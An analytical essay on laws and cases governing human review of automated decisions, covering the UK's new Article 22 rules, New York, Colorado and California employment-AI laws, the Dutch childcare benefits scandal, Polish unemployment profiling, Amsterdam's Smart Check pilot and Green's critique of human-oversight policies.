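The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed its rules on automated decisions. The lawyer Erskine-Fox writes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Article 22A now states in law that a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Companies must also consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which the ICO says can be difficult for reviewers to explain or challenge.

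Article 22B restricts solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. For most other decisions, a company no longer has to fit one of the old exceptions, such as consent. Under Article 22C's safeguards, it must instead tell people about the decision, let them comment on it, give them human intervention if they ask and allow them to contest it. Article 22D lets ministers specify in regulations what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the ICO's description of the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards".

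Under these rules, Uber could probably let software suspend a driver in Leeds without a person reviewing his case first, provided that it offered him the safeguards. He could get a human review only after losing access to the app, and he would have to ask for it. Many people may not know they can ask. The Dutch authority found in 2026 that nearly two in five people in the Netherlands were unaware of their right to human intervention, according to PPC Land.

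The British approach has some merit. If someone is taking fares on a stolen account, an immediate suspension protects passengers and the real driver. A review that a driver requests may also be more careful than one an employee performs 300 times a day, because the driver raises a specific objection. But the approach depends on good reviews afterwards, and the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) notes evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

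British public bodies must also ask themselves the right question and take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed to answer it, under the House of Lords' 1976 decision in *Tameside*. This duty would not apply to Uber, which is a private company. But if a licensing authority withdrew a driver's licence because Uber had reported him for fraud, he could argue that the official should have asked what the report was based on.

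This duty of reasonable inquiry addresses a weakness in the test of meaningful involvement. An official may have full authority and spend an hour on a file, yet never ask for the one document that would settle the matter. However, judges give officials wide discretion over how far to inquire, and generally intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries made. A decision would often stand even if the official made a few sensible checks and still got the facts wrong.

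### The proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening the EU's own rule. The proposal would turn Article 22 from a right into a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. It would also state that a company may rely on software alone even if a person could have made the decision. The proposal is separate from the AI Act amendments that took effect in July 2026, and it was still pending that August, when PPC Land described it.

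If the change to Article 22 had been law in 2018, Uber could have argued more easily that it needed automated suspensions to perform its contracts with drivers. It would still have had to persuade a court that the suspensions were necessary, which is easier for a suspected stolen account than for a run of poor reviews. Changing Article 22 alone would not remove the finding that Uber told drivers too little, because that finding is based on Article 13.

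### What a reviewer could have learned about the ratings

Employees who took the five parts of the test seriously might have saved some drivers' accounts. Neither the court case nor the fine gives a figure, because nobody measured how many flagged drivers had done nothing wrong. A reviewer probably would not have made the ratings easier to understand.

Suppose the software removes drivers whose average falls below 4.5 stars. A reviewer could explain that rule in one sentence, but the ratings alone would not show her why passengers gave a driver three stars. Some may have disliked his driving, and others the fare, the traffic or his accent. A careful reviewer could look for patterns, such as a cluster of low ratings on the night of a football match, but she could not recover reasons that passengers never gave.

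More transparency would help to some extent. The Dutch data protection authority says in its 2026 draft guidelines that an explanation should let people check whether the data about them is correct, according to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*. To do that, a driver would need to see at least some of the ratings behind his average, and roughly when passengers gave them. He might discover that several came from a week when someone else was using his account. But Uber would have to withhold some details so that he couldn't work out which passenger had complained about him.

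Human review is an even less obvious remedy in a newer case, which challenges how Uber's software sets pay and allocates trips. A foundation has brought this collective action for people who have driven for Uber in seven countries since December 2020. In WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, the foundation alleges that drivers still do not know exactly which data Uber uses, what it infers about them or how this affects their income. An employee can reasonably spend half an hour deciding whether to close an account, but nobody can review every trip offer in the few seconds before it expires. The foundation therefore wants Uber to stop making these decisions unlawfully, delete the personal data it used for its pricing and allocation models, and compensate the drivers, rather than add human reviewers.

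## New York, Colorado and California: proving that a person decided

An employer that scores job applicants or workers with software can nearly always say that a person made the final decision. Uber lost a case against three drivers in Amsterdam because it could not show what its reviewers had contributed. Three American laws treat this claim differently. New York City's Local Law 144 applies only if the software carries enough weight in the decision, and the employer is the first to judge whether it does. Colorado's rules presume that a score influenced the decision if the person deciding saw it. California will require someone to find supporting information before an employer disciplines or dismisses a worker based mainly on software output.

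### How much weight a score needs in New York

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. It covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation and that an employer uses to "substantially assist or replace" its own discretion in hiring or promotion. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly. The law applies only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way, such as a recruiter's opinion.

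The law applies if an employer gives the software's score 40% of the weight, an interview 35% and a writing test 25%. It does not apply if each counts for a third, although the score can still decide between two close candidates. Few hiring managers work with percentages, so in practice the employer has to describe how much the score mattered. A recruiter who reads CVs in order of score and stops after fifty might honestly say that she chooses whom to call, even though she never read the CV in 700th place because of its score.

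A covered employer must have an independent auditor compare how the tool treats applicants of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and notify applicants at least ten business days before using the tool. The notice must include the qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses and instructions for requesting an alternative process, but the city's rules do not oblige the employer to offer one. An audit may show that a tool favours men, but a rejected woman cannot learn from it why she scored badly, and the law gives her no right to an explanation or a human review.

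### 391 websites and a state audit

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites for these audits and notices. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

The count does not prove mass disobedience, although it looks like it. Some of the employers may not have used such software. Others may have used it and concluded, rightly or wrongly, that a recruiter's judgement counted for at least as much. An employer can also send the notice by email or put it in a job advertisement, so its absence from a website is not in itself a violation. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where someone outside the company sees nothing posted and cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law or falls outside it. They could not calculate a violation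 rate because nobody knows how many employers the law covered.

The definition also gives employers a reason to decide that they are not covered. A published audit showing a large gap between groups could help someone who sues for discrimination, while the fine for a first violation is at most $500.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, examined the city's enforcement in a report published in December 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The auditors could not confirm these cases because they faced much the same difficulty as the students. Still, the gap suggests that the department's review was not very thorough.

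The department relied mainly on complaints and received two in about two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's 311 helpline about hiring software, 75% did not reach the department. Even a good helpline would have been of limited use, because applicants who never receive a notice have little reason to suspect there is anything to complain about.

### What Colorado requires

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that never took effect. Its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers decisions made from 1 January 2027 in areas that include hiring, lending, housing and public benefits. It applies when a tool "materially influences" a decision, which means that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. Unlike in New York, the output does not have to be the most important factor.

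The Attorney General adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. The table combines the statute with the rules' deadlines, as reported in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters.

| When | What the employer must do |
|---|---|
| Before using the tool in a decision | Give a clear notice, for which a prominent link near the application form can be enough |
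| Within 30 days of a rejection | Describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language, and explain the applicant's rights |
| Within 15 days of a request | Provide further information about the tool |
| Within 10 days of a request for human review | Confirm the request |
| Within 45 days | Finish the review |
| For three years after the decision | Keep records that show compliance |

The statute sets few standards for the explanation. A draft of the rules from August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), was much more specific. The explanation would have to give the principal reasons for the decision, as American lenders' notices do, and citing the employer's "internal standards" would not be enough. If the software had inferred something about the applicant, such as her socioeconomic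 status from her job history and location, the employer would have to disclose the inference and the data behind it. An employer that could not accurately explain why the tool had influenced the decision would be breaking the law. This comes close to banning black boxes for such decisions, although an employer could still rely on a post-hoc explanation whose accuracy is hard to check.

An applicant can ask the employer to correct factual mistakes in her data, such as a wrong graduation date, but the statute excludes opinions, predictions and scores. She can also request meaningful human review. Under the statute, the reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision, consider the primary evidence available, have access to the principal factors behind the output, and not "default to the system output". Under the adopted rules, AI may not assist in the review.

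Employers must provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which is its main limit. According to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), the adopted rules specify when a company can decline a request. An employer that receives thousands of applications for one job might want to use this exception, but its applicants are the least likely to have had a person look at their CVs during the initial screening.

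Nobody yet knows whether these rules work. A court order has paused enforcement of Colorado's law while the AI company xAI challenges it, and Staney reports that the pause lasts until two weeks after the judge rules. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that xAI sued in April over the law that the current one replaced.

### Rebutting the presumption for one applicant

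The adopted rules presume that an output materially influenced a decision if it ranks, scores, classifies or recommends a person and the employer reviewed it before or during the decision. An earlier draft had a similar presumption. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* said it would apply to most software that screens applicants or ranks CVs.

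A hypothetical furniture company in Denver wants to hire a catalogue designer. Sixty people apply, and software scores each of them from 0 to 100. The manager interviews the five with the highest scores, studies their portfolios, and can see their scores while she decides. She hires a designer who scored 81 and rejects one who scored 58.

The presumption applies to the rejected finalist because the manager saw his score. The rules include a similar example, in which a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews everyone and also looks at the scores. The manager can probably rebut the presumption, but only with evidence of the review.

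That evidence concerns the person who decided. She must have independently analysed substantial information other than the score, with enough time, authority and expertise to do it. For the finalist who scored 58, the company might produce:

- the manager's notes from the day of the interview, saying that his layouts were inconsistent and that he had never prepared files for a printer;
- calendar entries showing 45 minutes for the interview and 20 for the portfolio;
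- a document giving her the final say on whom to hire;
- her own ten years as a designer.

Under the rules, it would also help if she had previously gone against the software, perhaps by hiring someone it ranked fourth.

Notes written at the time of the decision are the most important item. A paragraph that someone in personnel writes six months later, after a letter from the Attorney General, is much weaker evidence. Notes that only repeat the software's reasons are also weak, because the manager could have written them just by reading the screen. She could strengthen her case by writing down her own ranking before she opens the scores.

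Even good notes don't prove that the score had no effect. The manager may have looked harder for faults in the portfolio because the candidate had scored 58, perhaps without realizing it. The rebuttal shows that she did enough work to reach her own conclusion, which is probably as much as an employer can show.

The company has no such evidence for the 55 applicants she never interviewed, because the software alone decided that nobody would open their portfolios. The company will therefore have to send them explanations and offer them their rights, whatever it can prove about the finalists. Once it has a process for those 55 people, including the four rejected finalists takes little extra work, so it may not try to rebut the presumption for them.

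The finalist might prefer that. If the company's records of how a person decided are good enough for the rebuttal to succeed, the law treats the tool as not having materially influenced his rejection and gives him no right to an explanation, a correction or a review.

Timing is also a problem. The employer has to give the first notice before it uses the tool, when it cannot know how carefully the manager will review each applicant, so a cautious employer will give the notice to everyone.

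### Corroboration in California

California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, applies from 1 July 2027 and covers discipline and dismissal rather than hiring. According to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), a blog essay that draws on law firms' analyses, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, and if they rely primarily on one, a human reviewer must corroborate its output. The reviewer must use supporting information, such as managers' evaluations, personnel records, the person's work, peer reviews or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

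SB 947 requires more than the power to override. A reviewer who has only that power can leave a recommendation in place without having an opinion either way, but under SB 947 an output cannot be used unless someone can support it.

A warehouse worker's scanner might be idle for 47 minutes, which the software reports as time off task. A reviewer who only checks the dashboard can confirm that the software reported this figure, but not whether the worker was working. To corroborate the claim, the reviewer would have to ask the worker or the shift supervisor, who might remember that the conveyor had jammed.

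The essay's main objection is that the reviewer may end up checking the software against its own numbers. The list of supporting information reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The woman's personnel file may contain three earlier warnings that all came from the same scanner data, and her manager's evaluation may be low because he reads the same dashboard each month. The four documents then appear to agree, although they all come from one measurement. A reviewer would need to trace the source of each document's information, and someone with twenty cases to finish may not.

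Knowing that supervisors can override a system reveals little about whether they do. In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon told the US labour board that the company's system generated warnings and dismissals "without input from supervisors". A company spokesperson later denied that the system dismissed people automatically, and Amazon said supervisors could override it. Its Baltimore warehouse, with about 2,500 full-time staff, dismissed roughly 300 for inefficiency in about a year. Those figures do not include how many dismissals supervisors stopped, which is needed to judge how often they intervened.

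After the decision, the worker receives a written notice that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a person corroborated its output. She can ask for a description of the data about her that the system used. She cannot sue under the act, which the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce with penalties of up to $500 per violation.

The word "primarily" may cause the same problem as New York's definition. An employer can say that the idle time was one of several considerations, and then it does not have to provide corroboration or notice.

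### Exemption against presumption

New York's law and, to a lesser extent, SB 947 release an employer from duties if people played a large enough part in the decision. California's separate privacy rules on automated decisions, which apply from 1 January 2027, do this more explicitly. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), these rules cover a tool only if it makes a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

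As written, that test is close to Colorado's list of evidence for a rebuttal, and the manager at the furniture company could probably pass both. The two laws differ when an employer has kept no records. In California, the employer can conclude that its manager was involved, do nothing further, and hope that no regulator asks. Colorado's law presumes that the tool is covered, so an employer with no evidence has to send the explanation and offer the review.

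An exemption therefore gives an employer a reason to add a person to the process, and the easiest way to do that is to have someone click "approve". A regulator can challenge a nominal review but must first discover it. Under a presumption, a nominal review is nearly useless to the employer, because the click proves only that somebody saw the score.

The presumption, however, gives employers a reason to keep good records, which do not guarantee good decisions. An employer could give its managers a form that requires two sentences each on "strengths" and "concerns", and managers in a hurry might have a chatbot write them. Since departures from the software count as evidence, an employer might also encourage a few overrides a month to create a record of them. Colorado's list does not include whether the managers' decisions were better than the software's.

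Employers can also redesign the process to avoid the law, and Law and the Workplace's *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* (2026) advises them to consider it. This could help applicants if a company hides the scores until the manager has finished her own assessment, or stops using them to choose interviewees. But the company might instead replace the scores with written summaries, because the statute excludes tools that an individual uses solely to summarise or organise information for human review. If a language model's summary omits a designer's most relevant job, the manager may reject him because of the omission, even though she never saw a score.

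The presumption has force only if someone investigates. Colorado General Assembly records show an appropriation of $46,190 for the first fiscal year, which assumes the Department of Law will need an additional 0.4 of a full-time employee. The law is in operation for only six months of that year, but the budget is still small for a law that applies to most large employers in the state.

### Employers' objections

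Businesses have objected most strongly to the presumption. In the October draft, it applied when the output was also "consistent with the outcome". Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that this test confuses correlation with causation. If the software is accurate and the manager is competent, they will usually agree, so the rule "penalizes accuracy". It would also weaken employers' incentive to have people review decisions, because review would no longer keep them outside the law's scope.

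Crenshaw is right that a manager's agreement with a score does not prove that the score influenced her. But an employer that fails to rebut the presumption only has to explain the rejection and consider a request for review, which is a modest consequence when a competent manager's decision happened to match the score. The failure does not mean that the employer discriminated against anyone. The manager is also much better placed than the applicant to show what she looked at.

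The objection about vagueness is stronger. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* asked for objective indicators that a person had stayed meaningfully involved, such as the authority to consider other factors and reject a recommendation. The adopted list of evidence partly meets this request, but it does not define "substantial" information or the time "reasonably necessary". It is unclear, for example, whether a recruiter needs three minutes or ten to review a CV. A fixed number would be clearer, but the same number is unlikely to suit both a dishwasher's application and a surgeon's.

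Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months to comply and complained that the Department of Law had published no quantitative estimate of the cost. Employers got about six weeks between the rules' adoption and the date the law takes effect. The October draft also required them to name every source of an applicant's data, including any that a vendor or data broker had used. A small company that buys its software may be unable to identify those sources. Colorado includes nonprofits and has no exemption for small organisations, whereas California's privacy rules generally exempt businesses below certain revenue and data thresholds.

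The short deadline is less harsh while enforcement is on hold. Until 2030, the Attorney General must also generally give an employer 60 days to correct a fixable violation, unless it was knowing or repeated. The time employers spend on reviews will depend mostly on how many people request one. For example, if 3% of 1,000 rejected applicants request a review and each review takes an hour, the employer needs 30 hours of a trained person's time. Nobody has published real figures for how many applicants request a review or how long each review takes.

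In California, the employment lawyer Danielle Ochs told the Guardian that "10 hoops you have to jump through per tool" did not reflect reality, according to SmarterArticles. Governor Newsom had vetoed an earlier version of the bill in 2025 because he thought its notification requirements would affect businesses using even the most innocuous tools. The legislature responded by removing the requirement for advance notice. A warehouse worker may therefore not learn that software was timing her breaks until she receives her dismissal letter.

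## Benefit and unemployment scoring: what officials did with the scores

The Dutch tax authorities, Poland's job centres and the city of Amsterdam all used scoring systems, but officials handled the cases themselves and could reach a different conclusion. Human involvement was therefore rarely in doubt, whereas Uber and the employers covered by Colorado's law have to show that a person really took part in a decision. The three European welfare systems differed in how much staff knew about the scores and what they could do about them.

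### What Dutch officials saw

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of childcare for parents who work or study, from a third for families with high incomes to 96% for some with low incomes. It pays in advance and works out the exact amount later, so families sometimes have to pay money back.

From 2013 the Dutch tax authorities, which run the childcare benefit scheme, used a risk model to decide which applications to check. According to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), the model compared each new or changed application with past examples of correct and incorrect ones. It used several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare, and produced a score between 0 and 1. Each month, officials received the 100 highest-scoring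 applications.

An official could check the details on file, phone the parents, ask them for documents or invite them to an office. Payment could be held up in the meantime. If the official found nothing wrong, the parents received the benefit and any arrears.

The officials could not see which indicators had raised the score, and the tax authorities confirmed in writing that the employee handling a case did not know why the system had selected it. For example, a family might score high mainly because the nursery was 60 kilometres from their home. An official who knew this could ask about it and learn that the mother worked next door to the nursery. Without that information, the official would know only that the family was among the 100 riskiest and would have to search the whole file for something wrong. The official might well find a small mistake unrelated to the score.

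One of the indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The data protection authority confirmed its use from March 2016 to October 2018, and the tax authorities said they had used it since 2013. Foreigners who live in the Netherlands lawfully can receive the benefit, but the model had no indicator for lawful residence. A director told investigators that lacking Dutch citizenship raised the score but could not produce a high score on its own. The tax authorities dropped the indicator when retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors. Officials reviewing cases could not see the indicator, so they could not have objected to it.

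But showing officials the indicators might not have been enough. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes searches that officials ran themselves, separately from the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Officials who already treated nationality as a sign of fraud might have accepted "not a Dutch citizen" as a good reason for suspicion.

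The data protection authority also had trouble getting accurate information. In July 2017 the tax authorities told it that they did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. In April 2019 the director conceded that this statement had not been correct or complete. The data protection authority concluded that using nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory. It later fined the finance minister, who is responsible for the tax authorities, €2.75 million over the processing of applicants' nationality, according to the Dutch technology news site Computable.

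### What happened to the families

An official who found even a small mistake could label the parents fraudsters. Amnesty International reports that a missing signature on a childcare contract, or a late payment of the parents' own share, was enough for the tax authorities to reclaim all the benefits the family had received and stop future payments. The bill could easily reach tens of thousands of euros. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer.

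Parents labelled as fraudsters who owed more than €3,000 were automatically recorded as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence. Nobody checked whether this was true, and this label prevented the parents from repaying in instalments. Some families lost their homes. The problem in this part of the affair was the €3,000 rule itself, which anyone could have understood, so explaining it better would not have helped.

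The tax authorities, who employed the officials, also had a reason to want repayments. They had to show that their fraud detection recovered enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover its costs, and an official who cleared a family contributed nothing to that target.

The model was only one part of the affair, though a small but important one according to Amnesty International. The data protection authority reports that the team investigating organised fraud did not use the model to select its cases, although it sometimes looked up the scores of people already under suspicion. About 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims by mid-2021, but that figure covers the whole affair, so it does not measure the harm the model did. The Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021, after the government had promised wrongly accused parents at least €30,000 each.

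The EU AI Act's high-risk duties would have required the officials to be able to interpret the score. That would have made their checks more focused and might have exposed the citizenship indicator years earlier. But officials who fully understood the score would still have applied rules under which a missing signature could ruin a family financially.

### Poland's three profiles

Polish job centres used a much simpler system from 2014 to 2019. Staff interviewed each unemployed person at a computer, and the software gave each piece of information 0 to 8 points, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights. The total placed the person in one of three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. According to HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, 2% of people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

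People in the third profile were less likely to get help. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that single mothers, people with disabilities and people in rural areas were more likely to be placed in it.

A system that adds up points is about as easy to understand as a lender's scorecard, so this one was opaque because it was secret rather than complex. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, an academic paper on the reform, reports that the central authorities promoted profiling as a technical solution that guaranteed transparency. Yet the law specified little beyond three profiles with different kinds of support. People who came to the job centres did not know how the system worked.

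Its simplicity also hid some political choices. Somebody had to decide how many points each answer was worth, and therefore who would get less help. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, a study of the tool, argues that systems like this often escape public attention because they are seen as purely technical.

The staff were better informed than most reviewers because they had just spoken to the person. But on one question they had to choose the main obstacle to returning to work from 22 set answers. If a woman in a village could not take a job because the only bus back arrived after the nursery had closed, the interviewer would have to choose either transport or childcare, despite having just heard that the problem was the two combined.

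She could in principle get the profile changed afterwards, but HIIG reports that the rules made this difficult. Many people felt that their profile kept them from getting the help they wanted. The interviewers had the information that the Dutch officials lacked, but little power to act on it.

As with Uber's risk team, a low number of changes would therefore not prove that staff agreed with the software. An interviewer could also have chosen different answers to get a different profile, without anyone recording an override. The government's own evaluation makes general agreement less likely, although a tool that staff consider useless can still give the right answer. According to AlgorithmWatch, 44% of local job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% thought the system should change.

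Many unemployed people challenged their profiles under administrative law. Poland's Human Rights Commissioner also referred the system to the Constitutional Court, mainly on the formal ground that parliament should have specified in a statute what data the tool could use. The government decided to scrap the system, and job centres stopped using it in 2019. A statute listing the data would have met the Commissioner's main objection without giving staff any more power to correct bad profiles.

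### Amsterdam tests Smart Check

Amsterdam tried much harder to avoid these problems. Its staff already screened welfare applications for mistakes and passed doubtful ones to investigators, who could ask for bank statements, call applicants in for a meeting or visit their homes. The city wanted a model called Smart Check to take over the first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people, reject a larger share of those it investigated, and treat vulnerable groups fairly.

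*Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an investigation by the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports, analysed the city's Smart Check model. The model was an explainable boosting machine, which calculates a score largely by adding up a separate contribution from each input, so people can see what raised the score. None of its 15 inputs stated the applicant's gender or ethnic background. Applications scoring above 0.56 went to an investigator. The city said in the Dutch government's public register of algorithms, on Overheid.nl, that an employee would check what the model flagged and that the city had analysed the model for bias.

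Before putting the model into use, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts reinvestigate the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The results for the original model were as follows.

| | Dutch citizens | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
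| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The first three rows suggest that the model was unfair to people without Dutch citizenship. The last row suggests the opposite, because a flag on a Dutch citizen was more likely to be wrong. The city chose to equalise the figures in the second row. It reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, and that the groups should share that harm equally.

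Improving one row can make another worse. Suppose the city had reduced wrong flags among applicants without Dutch citizenship from 17.68% to 13.70% of that group and changed nothing else. The model would still have correctly flagged 35.36% of them, for a total of 49.06%, so 28% of the flags in that group would have been wrong. The figure for Dutch citizens would have stayed at about 40%, so the gap in the last row would have grown from about 6 percentage points to about 12. Lighthouse Reports found the same trade-off in the real data.

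To reduce the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had needed investigation, it gave more weight to applicants with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western ones. It did the reverse for cases that had not needed investigation. Before the change, non-Western applicants were almost twice as likely as Western applicants to be wrongly flagged. Afterwards, the two groups were wrongly flagged at almost the same rate, but the gap between parents and people without children had grown.

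### Why the city stopped

The city then used the reweighted model on all incoming applications from June to August 2023, with real consequences for applicants. The bias came back in a different form, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged and Dutch citizens now more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants. The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and investigators were barely more likely to find a problem than under the old process. In late November 2023 the city announced that it was shelving the project.

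Part of the trouble came from the training data. More than half of the past cases were labelled as needing investigation, while staff using the old process had flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on such data will tend to flag too many people. The city could probably have corrected that by raising the 0.56 threshold, but it was harder to explain why the bias had reversed. The city also admitted that the labels were partly subjective.

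Because the model was readable, the city could check how each of the 15 inputs affected a score and look for ones that might stand in for a protected characteristic. But the tests that exposed the bias compared the model's mistakes across groups, and the city could have run the same tests on a black box. The city also could not tell from reading the model whether the caseworkers' judgments used as training labels were right.

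Openness also let outsiders follow the project from the first model to the failed pilot. The city gave journalists its code and documentation, and ran tests for them on data that privacy law did not allow it to share. The journalists still had to trust the totals it sent back, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier figures. MIT Technology Review (2025), which took part in the investigation, reports that the city found the system neither fair nor effective.

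The human investigators prevented wrong flags from becoming automatic refusals, and their findings gave the city the evidence it needed to stop. But they could not spare wrongly flagged applicants the investigation itself, which the city had wanted to prevent. A woman whose application was fine still had her bank statements read before an investigator cleared her.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

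Amsterdam treated human review as one safeguard among several. Many governments rely on it much more heavily, and Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that they should not. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on public-sector algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

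Green first objects that the evidence does not support any of the three approaches. A ban on solely automated decisions encourages nominal human sign-offs. Human discretion often makes decisions worse, because people are bad at judging which outputs are wrong. In several American jurisdictions, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which increased detention. They also tended to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they were.

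The third approach asks for reviewers who can override the system, understand it and avoid relying on it too much. Green objects that most officials in high-stakes settings can already override the system and often do so badly. He adds that explanations can increase trust in wrong outputs, and that automation bias persists after training, as it did in Skitka's flight simulations. Controlled experiments with reviewers test these claims more directly.

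Green's second objection is that promising human review makes a bad system easier to adopt and makes it easier to blame junior staff when the system fails. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a faulty facial recognition match, the companies behind the technology and the police chief all blamed the investigators, though the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm for sorting job seekers as objective and precise, but described it as only a second opinion when critics pointed to its limits.

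A Wisconsin case shows how this can produce contradictory instructions. In *State v. Loomis*, the state's supreme court allowed judges to consult a risk score when sentencing, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so one that never does is useless.

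### Approval before use

Green proposes "institutional oversight", which would require an agency to justify a system before using it. Green does not want to remove the reviewers and let the software decide.

The agency would first ask whether the use should be banned outright. If not, it would consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how reliable the algorithm is. A reliable algorithm might make a routine decision mostly alone. If the decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide without it. In cases between these, people should decide by default, and the agency could add the algorithm only if research showed that it improved their decisions. On this view, a Polish interviewer should have decided alone what help the woman in the village needed, unless someone had shown that the points improved such decisions.

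Any planned human review would also need evidence. Developers would first run experiments with ordinary people, then with the officials who would use the system, and the agency would keep monitoring them afterwards. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's written case. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018.

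The evidence on reviewers is less uniform than Green's argument suggests. Green cites a study of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Green also accepts that algorithmic advice can make people's predictions more accurate. A reviewer who misses half of a system's mistakes may still be worth having if she reverses few of its correct results.

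An override is also not always clearly a mistake. A judge has to weigh more than the one outcome a pretrial risk score predicts, so a judge who departs from the score may be pursuing a legitimate aim that it leaves out. This does not justify the racial differences Green describes, but it makes a simple count of "bad" overrides less convincing.

The public approval stage may be the weakest part of the proposal. If a human reviewer can make a flawed system look legitimate, a vote by elected representatives can do so even more effectively. The Dutch tax authorities focused more on fraud partly because of political choices from 2011 onwards, and a parliament with the same priorities might well have approved the risk model in 2013. The requirement for evidence would have been better protection, because someone would have had to ask whether officials could usefully check a score without knowing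 the reasons for it.

Amsterdam came fairly close to Green's first stage. It tested the model on past applications before anyone could be harmed, then ran a limited pilot and stopped when the results were bad. This supports Green's proposal but also shows the limits of testing in advance. The reweighted model had looked much fairer on the earlier applications, and its new biases appeared only when the city used it on real people. An agency would therefore need to decide before a pilot what results would make it stop.

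### The UK Joint Committee on Human Rights

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026 by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, lists the limits of human oversight among the weaknesses of existing protections, along with a lack of transparency and of effective remedies. The committee warns that it is often unclear why AI systems produce their results, and that people may not even know a system is affecting them. Its examples include software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause.

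Green worries that agency leaders will pass the blame to frontline staff. The committee is concerned with an earlier step, in which large technology companies pass legal liability to the organisations that use their systems. Those organisations often have fewer resources and are less able to spot the risks. If a local council bought a faulty benefits tool, both could happen, and a caseworker could be blamed for a model that her employer had no way to examine.

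The committee wants an AI Bill, a new regulator, bans on the most dangerous uses and strong penalties. Its 20 recommendations would also place due diligence duties on both developers and deployers, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026). The committee's chapter on remedies covers prior approval for high-risk activities. This is closer to Green's proposal than to current British data protection law, under which people can often ask for a human review only after the decision. The government had two months to reply, but the deadline passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

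## Experiments in hiring and screening: do explanations help reviewers catch errors?

Green argues that explanations can make people trust wrong outputs. This is hard to check in a benefits office, where nobody knows exactly which outputs are wrong. Researchers running an experiment do know, so they can show two groups the same recommendations, give explanations to only one group, and compare which recommendations each group overrides.

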